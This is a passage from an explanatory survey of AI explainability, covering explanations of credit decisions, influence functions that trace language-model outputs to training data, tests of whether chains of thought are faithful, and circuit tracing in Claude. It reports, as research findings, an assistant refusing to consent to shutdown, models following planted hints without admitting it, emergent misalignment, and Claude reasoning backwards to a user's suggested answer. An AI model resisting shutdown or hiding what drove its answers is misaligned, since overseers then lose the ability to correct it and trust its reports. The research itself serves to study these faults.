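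So instead of building elaborate disguises like those of Slack and colleagues, a bank can choose among explanation methods, adjust their settings, change the group it compares applicants with, or train a slightly different model that is just as accurate. Each choice is defensible on its own. If an outside examiner can run the model, Bordt and colleagues would rather have them test its decisions directly, for example for racial bias. An examiner without that access can check little more than whether the explanation is consistent with the decision.

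People trust a human expert's explanations partly because they deal with the expert repeatedly and would eventually notice a false one. An applicant usually gets only one letter explaining a decision, and so has little chance to notice. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if a society doesn't want companies to have this discretion over explanations, it has to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require interpretable models, as Rudin proposed.

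Their argument is stronger against feature attribution than against counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. But the bank still chooses which true counterfactual to send, as Kenji's employer did. The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose between at least two methods. A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance, but the bank could still choose between equally accurate models.

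The legal part of the paper is dated. In 2022 it could still state that the GDPR contained no general right to explanation and that only the Court of Justice could settle how much explanation companies owed. The court has since recognised a right to explanation for automated decisions and required companies to give information they claim is secret to an authority or a court. That partly answers the objection, since a bank has less room to mislead someone who can inspect the system. But this happens only after a company claims secrecy and somebody challenges the claim, and most applicants will never receive more than the letter.

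### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Even an honest explanation may give an applicant no grounds for reversing a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out what would. Let $x$ be the true facts about Aisha and $\tilde{x}$ the facts in the bank's file. Let $p(x)$ be the real chance that people with her facts repay, $\hat{p}$ the model's estimate, and $\tau$ the lowest chance the bank accepts. Then

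$$\text{the bank should approve if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \text{and it does approve if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau.$$

If the two disagree, the decision is wrong by the bank's own standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues call it "epistemically contestable". Refusing someone who would have repaid is a stronger kind of error. It is "normatively contestable", because the bank wants to lend to people who repay. If the threshold is 80% and people like Aisha repay 75% of the time, refusing her follows the bank's rule, but she may be among the 75% who would repay.

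Supporters of explanation often suggest that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose the bank refuses Aisha at an income of £30,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at £30,100. Applicants this similar should surely get the same answer, so one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which sounds absurd. Suppose that a larger loan moves the model's estimate of the chance of repayment from 60% to 62%, while the true chance falls from 60% to 58%. The model is wrong about the larger loan, but if the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, it should refuse both. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts with common sense show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case,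 even if common sense is right. Common sense is often wrong, however. For example, a bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, even though they are close in age.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could do more. The first comes from the equally good models that Breiman described. Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 30 of the models would approve Aisha. If approval is right, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 30 are. Either way, a model from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share $a$ of the models would approve, the chance of error is at least

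$$\theta = \min(a,\, 1-a).$$

This assumes that the bank has her facts right and has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. If so, chance played a part in the refusal, but the refusal was not necessarily wrong, since 70 models still give the same result. A bank would find a 50–50 split much harder to defend. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the split to applicants.

Evidence that the data are wrong is more decisive. If Aisha proves that her debts are lower than the bank's record shows, and the model would approve her with the right figure, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this case, she would need to see the record and run the model on the corrected data. The third kind of evidence is information the model never considered. A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes and earlier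 drafts, and Aisha might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such evidence can show that a decision was wrong even if the model handled the available data perfectly.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have some rights to such evidence. The GDPR lets Aisha see her data, and if the decision was automated, she can present new facts to a person. It is less clear that a bank must train 99 more models for her, because the right to explanation concerns the procedure the bank actually used.

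All three kinds of evidence hold the bank to its own aims. They would not help Kenji if his employer's aims were themselves discriminatory; he would then need discrimination law. None of the three is a counterfactual explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested, which can be true yet give people nothing to contest.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) also separates explaining a decision from contesting it, and proposes a right to see the evidence before a dispute reaches court. It examined 11 cases in which people did not have this access, and only one ended in their favour. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and the paper does not claim that access would have changed the other ten.

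## 2020 to 2026: Tracing language-model outputs to training data

Language models have given people new reasons to want training data attribution, which the laws on automated decisions do not require, because these models learn from text that other people wrote. If a chatbot repeats a false story about somebody, the developer may want to find the source and remove it, and the person harmed may want to know whom to blame. Writers whose work made the chatbot useful may want a share of the revenue. Influence functions looked like a way to help all of them, but researchers had found that they can fail on much smaller networks before anyone applied them to a large language model.

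### Estimates that do not match retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated Koh and Liang's check against retraining on their small neural network and on much larger ones. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence, removed each in turn, continued training and compared the change in loss with the predicted change. The table gives the correlations for handwritten digits, with the networks roughly in order of size.

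| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with a median loss | Highest loss, no penalty on large parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.24 leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. The estimates were more accurate on small colour photographs, where most networks had correlations above 0.6 for the image with the highest loss. Basu and colleagues attribute the errors partly to network depth. The loss has sharper curvature in deeper networks, so a quadratic approximation is accurate over a shorter distance.

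Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test photographs they chose. But the retraining was itself unreliable. Training the network a little longer, without removing any photographs, lowered the loss on one of the two test photographs by 0.68. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much, so the comparison could not show whether the estimates were wrong. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of examples instead.

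### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Leave-one-out retraining usually starts from random parameters, but the formula starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their trained values.
- Developers usually stop training early, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
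- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The computer only approximates the multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

On every task Bae and colleagues tried, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch. In their view, the formula fairly accurately approximates a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), so they do not regard these three as errors. The PBRF can be built up in four steps.

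1. Start from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, wherever training happened to stop.
2. Instead of asking the model to get the training examples right, ask it to repeat its current outputs on them, mistakes included. By this standard $\theta^s$ is already perfect.
3. Subtract a little of the loss on the example $z$ that is to be removed, so that the model gains by doing worse on it.
4. Add a penalty for moving the parameters far from $\theta^s$.

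In symbols, the new parameters are

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ for removing one example. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the outputs have moved. For the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, it is half the squared difference between the old output and the new one.

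The measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 show the difference. Suppose training stopped early, at an estimate of 8 instead of the mean of 10. Retraining without 36 gives 3.5, a change of −4.5. This combines a rise of 2 from finishing the training with a fall of 6.5 from removing 36. Without the penalty in the fourth step, the PBRF minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-8)^2 - \tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12(36-\theta)^2$, which gives 1, a change of −7 that excludes the effect of longer training. The influence function predicts $-(36-8)/5 = -5.6$, which is too small by the same factor of 1.25 as before.

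Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen digit images, one at a time, from the training data of five networks and correlated the influence estimates with three kinds of result.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
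| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 images, correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction can easily arise by chance when there is no relationship. Most of the figures for retraining fall within that range, while the figures for the PBRF fall outside it.

Bae and colleagues point out that the PBRF still helps to find mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a journalist who asks whether a chatbot would have made a claim if it had been trained without her article, because the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if somebody pushed it slightly to do worse on the article. The field has largely accepted this distinction. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid that form's unrealistic assumptions.

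### Reaching 52 billion parameters

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in very large amounts of text. Koh and Liang's method is too slow at this scale because it repeats all its steps for every output traced. Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied them to a model with 52 billion.

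"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" replaced the Hessian with the related Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which never has negative curvature, and approximated $G$ using a method called EK-FAC. EK-FAC first treats the network's layers as independent, which splits $G$ into one block per layer. A block can still be enormous, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and its block therefore has a trillion entries.

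The next step uses the fact that the gradient for a weight is a product of the value that enters through the weight and the gradient at the output it leads to. If these two are statistically unrelated, the block for layer $l$ is approximately

$$G_l \approx A \otimes S,$$

where $A$ is a 1,000-by-1,000 table describing how the inputs vary together and $S$ is a similar table for the gradients at the outputs. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one table multiplies every entry of the other. Two million numbers now stand in for a trillion.

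The two tables also supply a million directions, collected in a table $Q$, along which the curvature is easy to handle. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction afresh, which corrects part of the error from assuming that inputs and gradients are unrelated. With these curvatures in $\Lambda$, the product that influence functions need is

$$(G_l+\lambda I)^{-1}v \approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top v,$$

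which only requires dividing by a million separate numbers. The developer fits the tables once and reuses them for every output.

Grosse and colleagues included only some of the network's layers and left out attention, the part that relates tokens to one another. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving out attention on a very small language model. The accuracy score fell from 0.61 to 0.52, which the paper describes as acceptable for the computation saved.

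Grosse and colleagues still needed a gradient for every training passage, so they processed dozens of outputs together and scanned only a fraction of the training text, at least 10 million passages. For models with up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as the older method did and took much less time. They did not test how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training.

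### From shared words to shared themes

One of the traced outputs came from an early Anthropic assistant. When asked whether it consented to being shut down, the assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top training passages only shared words with this answer, such as a news report that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's lonely computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

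The pattern was similar for a school arithmetic problem about selling hair clips. The small model's top passages included a court case about clips that held up a lift, while the large model's were worked solutions to other mathematical problems. For simple facts, such as what the Consumer Price Index measures (inflation), even the small model's top passages often contained the answer. Models therefore seem to learn facts from text that states them, and larger models seem to learn procedures from text that shows how to do something similar.

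Influence was spread over many training passages. A passage with an influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole output by about 2.7, and one with an influence of 0.1 raises it by about 11%. For the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They found no clear copying except in famous quotations, where all of the 100 most influential passages contained nearly the same text.

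"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) showed that word order mattered more than expected. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much training on various sentences would help the model complete it. Paraphrases helped as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped much less, and no more than a sentence with the name but not the office. Influence functions only describe small changes to a finished model, so this result does not rule out a model learning the fact from the reversed sentence over a full course of training.

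### Facts and a simple word search

A passage that looks relevant to an output may not have helped produce it. Researchers therefore compared influence functions with BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the language model, so its rankings don't depend on what the model learned.

The results for facts, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, were discouraging. Chang and colleagues (2025) developed TrackStar, an influence method for large models, and found that it was worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, influential documents tended to show how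 to solve that kind of problem rather than contain the answer, which fits the hair-clip example.

These tests assume that the model learned a fact from the passages that state it. If it learned that Paris is in France partly from thousands of sentences that mention Paris but not France, an accurate influence method would rank some of those sentences highly, and BM25 could score better on the tests while identifying the model's sources less accurately. To check the assumption, researchers have to control what the model learns from.

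### Removing a property and looking for it again

In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical patterns and a collection of facts. They studied each property in three steps.

1. They removed every training sentence that their filters identified as having the property.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on what remained, and kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
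3. They checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each item had the property.

For grammar, a test item was a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one:

$$\Delta\mathcal I(z) = \mathcal I(z, s^+) - \mathcal I(z, s^-).$$

Subtracting cancels the influence that both members of the pair share, such as the influence of sentences about boys. They computed influence with three methods. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final correction, TrackStar uses a simpler approximation of the curvature, and GradSim ignores curvature. The table gives the highest share that any of the three methods reached.

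| Property | Top ten with the property | Compared with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Better |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | Up to 51% | Better |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% | Much worse (BM25 found 100%) |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Better |
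| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Better |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest, so the curvature is worth computing. BM25 did poorly on facts partly because of the test's design. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after the subtraction BM25 matches only on "France". It did much better when given only the correct sentence.

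Removing sentences lowered accuracy more for grammar than for facts. In the largest model, removing the sentences with words like "anymore" cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to chance. For quantifiers after "there", the larger models stayed above chance, probably because the filter missed some sentences. On the facts that Wikipedia supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The figures for facts are based on few cases, since only 261 facts met the condition in step 2 for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the other.

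For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had divided each gradient by its length so that outliers would not dominate, as they had for the insurer. They think this gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

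But the sentences with only one name were not necessarily mistakes, because some of them may have helped the model learn the fact. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed a fact, they also deleted sentences that mentioned just one of the two names, unless that name was very common. They then counted such sentences as misses when they appeared in the top ten.

### Evidence without the pattern

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether sentences that don't show a grammatical pattern still help a model learn it. They trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by their influence on each of 15 patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that showed it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained from scratch. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with the same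 lengths and similarly common words.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 patterns and with all five sets of starting values. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. Removing a pattern's influential sentences mainly affected that pattern, lowering accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

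This is good evidence that influence scores can identify sentences that affect learning even when a reader would not see their relevance. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". The low shares in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment therefore understate how well the scores work. However, Dai and colleagues' results hold for groups of 60,000 and do not show that any single sentence was ranked correctly.

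### Chance, and following one training run

Even perfect leave-one-out retraining gives an unstable estimate of one document's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that the result depends heavily on random variation between training runs, such as different starting values. Suppose that removing an article raises the loss on some output by 0.01 on average, but the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer would need about 800 runs with the article and 800 without it to detect the effect at the usual level of confidence.

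One way around this is to ask about the run that actually produced the model. Methods that do so "unroll" the training. They take the nudge that an example gave the parameters at one step and follow it through all the later steps. If the example $z$ took part in step $s$ and training ended at step $T$, the predicted change in loss from skipping it there is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s),$$

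where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of step $t$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90% of the nudge, so 12% is left after 20 steps. The formula doesn't require training to have finished or the loss to be shaped like a bowl.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing versions assumed the simplest training rule, whereas most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared its predictions with real runs that skipped an example at one step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation with these runs rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33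 to 0.67 at the lowest rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Errors grow with the step size and with the number of steps remaining after the skipped one, which is a problem for long training runs.

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, also unrolls training. Sindlinger and colleagues say it may agree more closely with leave-one-out retraining, but they did not test it because it does not scale well to many outputs. Unrolling requires a detailed record of the training run, which outsiders do not have.

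### Tracing a trait instead of a sentence

Developers often want to know why a model tends to flatter people or give dangerous advice, not why it wrote one particular sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace such a trait directly. They use a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that goes with the trait, and replace the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of the activity along $v$:

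$$\mathcal I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activity at one layer for the text $x$.

They tested concept influence on emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing the examples chosen by concept influence reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. In one case, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while concept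 influence traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

A much faster method measures how strongly each training example activates $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds for influence functions. It failed to find the harmful examples in some of the artificial datasets, but it did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that this method ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. All of these methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

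### Debugging, payment and blame

The evidence best supports using these methods for debugging. A developer can remove the highest-ranked data, retrain the model and check whether the fault is gone, as Kowal and colleagues did, so the scores only have to be a better guide than chance. Retraining a very large model from the start is too expensive for this, but developers can often afford to repeat the last stage of training, which uses a much smaller dataset.

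Paying data owners requires more, because the size of each score would determine how much each owner gets. As in regression, duplicates can hide one another's influence, so two newspapers that print the same agency report may both get almost nothing even if the model depends on it. When Grosse and colleagues traced the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top-ranked passage contained the exact words but had an influence of only 0.009, presumably because the line appears in so many places. Anyone designing a payment scheme would also have to decide how to treat text with negative influence and whether to pay for fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

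The amounts would also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks. Methods of the same kind, such as gradient-based ones, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but agreement between different kinds was low and depended on the task. If an AI company could choose the method, it could pick one that favoured its own data or its business partners, much as a bank can choose which true explanation to send. Specifying the method in a contract or a law would prevent that, but no method is yet accurate enough to be the obvious choice.

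Assigning blame is even harder. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses somebody of a crime, and an old blog post ranks as the most influential training document. Before blaming the blogger, we would want to know whether the chatbot would have made the accusation without the post. Influence functions do not estimate that, and the thin spread of influence across the training data suggests that the chatbot would often have made it anyway. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong attributions could lead to unfair payments and unwarranted blame. If the chatbot copied the accusation word for word, an ordinary text search of the training data would be better evidence.

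A correct attribution would not necessarily shift responsibility away from the developer. Even if a science-fiction scene helped teach a model to plead for its life, nobody would expect the novelist to answer for it, because the developer chose the data, trained the model and released it. A regulator could use attribution scores to question those choices, such as by asking why the developer kept a source that its own analysis had linked to dangerous advice. To do so, the regulator would need access to the training data and the power to order a test in which the developer trains a smaller model without that source.

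## 2023 to 2026: Explaining language models by their own words and their internal workings

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Researchers couldn't ask boosted trees or image classifiers, so they had to compute explanations from outside the model. A language model will write fluent reasons for almost anything, and since 2023 researchers have been testing whether those reasons are true. Others have traced the calculations inside the network, which sometimes lets them compare those calculations with the model's own explanation.

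### Reasons before and after the answer

Reasons that a model gives after its answer are more predicted text, and they may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, is more plausible as an explanation because each new token depends on the earlier ones. The model can therefore write down a partial result and use it later, as people do on paper. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this improves their answers to hard questions.

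Still, the model may not need the written steps. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, or added mistakes to them, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same without the last five steps, the model did not need those steps to reach it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the effect varied a lot from task to task.

Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem for some tasks by having a model translate the question into a short program, which a computer then runs. The program both produces the answer and explains it, much like one of Rudin's rule lists. But the translation remains unexplained, and most open-ended questions can't be written as programs.

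### Planting a hint

An answer can also depend on something that the written steps leave out. Researchers test for this in four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

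Suppose a bank's language model recommends approving Aisha's mortgage, but recommends refusing it when someone adds a note saying the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model's reasoning then discusses only her debts, it leaves out the note that changed the recommendation.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their hints included answers from a supposed expert and example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern in their positions. Models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so length and detail are not evidence that an account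 is honest.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint.

| Young's results | Share that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 models (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest of the 12 models (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
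| Hints that appeal to consistency, all models | 35.5% |
| Hints that the user favours an answer, all models | 53.9% |

A model's training method and family predicted its score better than its size did. The scores also depend on how the cases are classified, so the table should not be read as showing progress since 2025. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In one comparison, agreement between classifiers on hints about what the user favours was barely better than chance.

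In a keyword count from the same study, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, users who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Predicting the next answer

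Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests depend on models being easy to mislead. Stronger models are misled by fewer hints, which leaves the tests less to measure, whether or not the models' explanations have improved. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

In their test, a model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another real patient who differs in at most two recorded facts. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

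$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, business and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Günther and colleagues wanted explanations to be useful in this way, but Mayne and colleagues measured that usefulness as an average instead of a certainty.

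A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model's general beliefs about heart disease could shape both its answers and its explanations, which would give the same result even if the model had no access to the calculation that produced a particular answer.

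Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who read only the first answer would have thought the victims' sex played no part.

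In the income task, explanations were misleading more often when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when the difference was in race or sex. This is mild evidence against the worry that models mainly hide social bias. It doesn't help Kenji, because his employer's model might be an exception.

Researchers have tried training models to give more faithful reasons, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an improvement on one test may not carry over to others. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish some, use different ones. Customers therefore can't easily compare products.

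### Finding concepts among the neurons

Mechanistic interpretability studies the numbers a model's layers compute, called activations, rather than what the model writes about itself. One approach is to find out what each artificial neuron responds to. This sometimes worked in image networks, where researchers found neurons that detect wheels or cars, but most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

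For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

- Texas: (1, 0)
- rabbits: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. But if only one concept is present at a time, you can tell which one it is from the two numbers together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover such concepts. It turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

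$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{in}}\,a + b), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{out}}\,f.$$

Training adjusts $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards rebuilding the activations accurately, and the second rewards using few features. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so one unit of "rabbits" gives the same activations as two units of "rabbits" plus one each of "Texas" and "tax". The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

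Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They label each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it, or have a language model do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that the feature could affect what the model wrote.

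### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects the features in an "attribution graph".

1. They train features to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, stays as it is.
2. They put these features in place of the original parts, which gives a "replacement model".
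3. For one prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original output, and they hold attention fixed.
4. They compute how much each active feature adds to each later one. With attention fixed, this is just the feature's activity times a weight, and the contributions add up.
5. They discard the least important features and connections. This typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

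Without the correction terms, their largest replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, excluding easy tokens. The corrections make the outputs match, but the replacement may still compute them differently. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Graphs and features are also statistics in Bordt and colleagues' sense, since they reduce a huge function to something a person can read.

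In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

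### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the result and led to a feature for sums near 92. Another handled only the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a separate way, through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. (Training data attribution might find the texts behind the description, but wouldn't show which method the model used.)

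The model described a correct way to add that would be useful to a pupil, but it did not add that way itself. It gave the description after a one-word answer, so the example is weak evidence about chains of thought, in which the model might have carried the 1 in writing.

Two other examples concern chains of thought. To find the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it said in its written steps. In a harder problem, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. The graph shows that the model divided 4 by 5 and then wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The real value is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.) When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's answer, the model changed its written steps to reach the new one.

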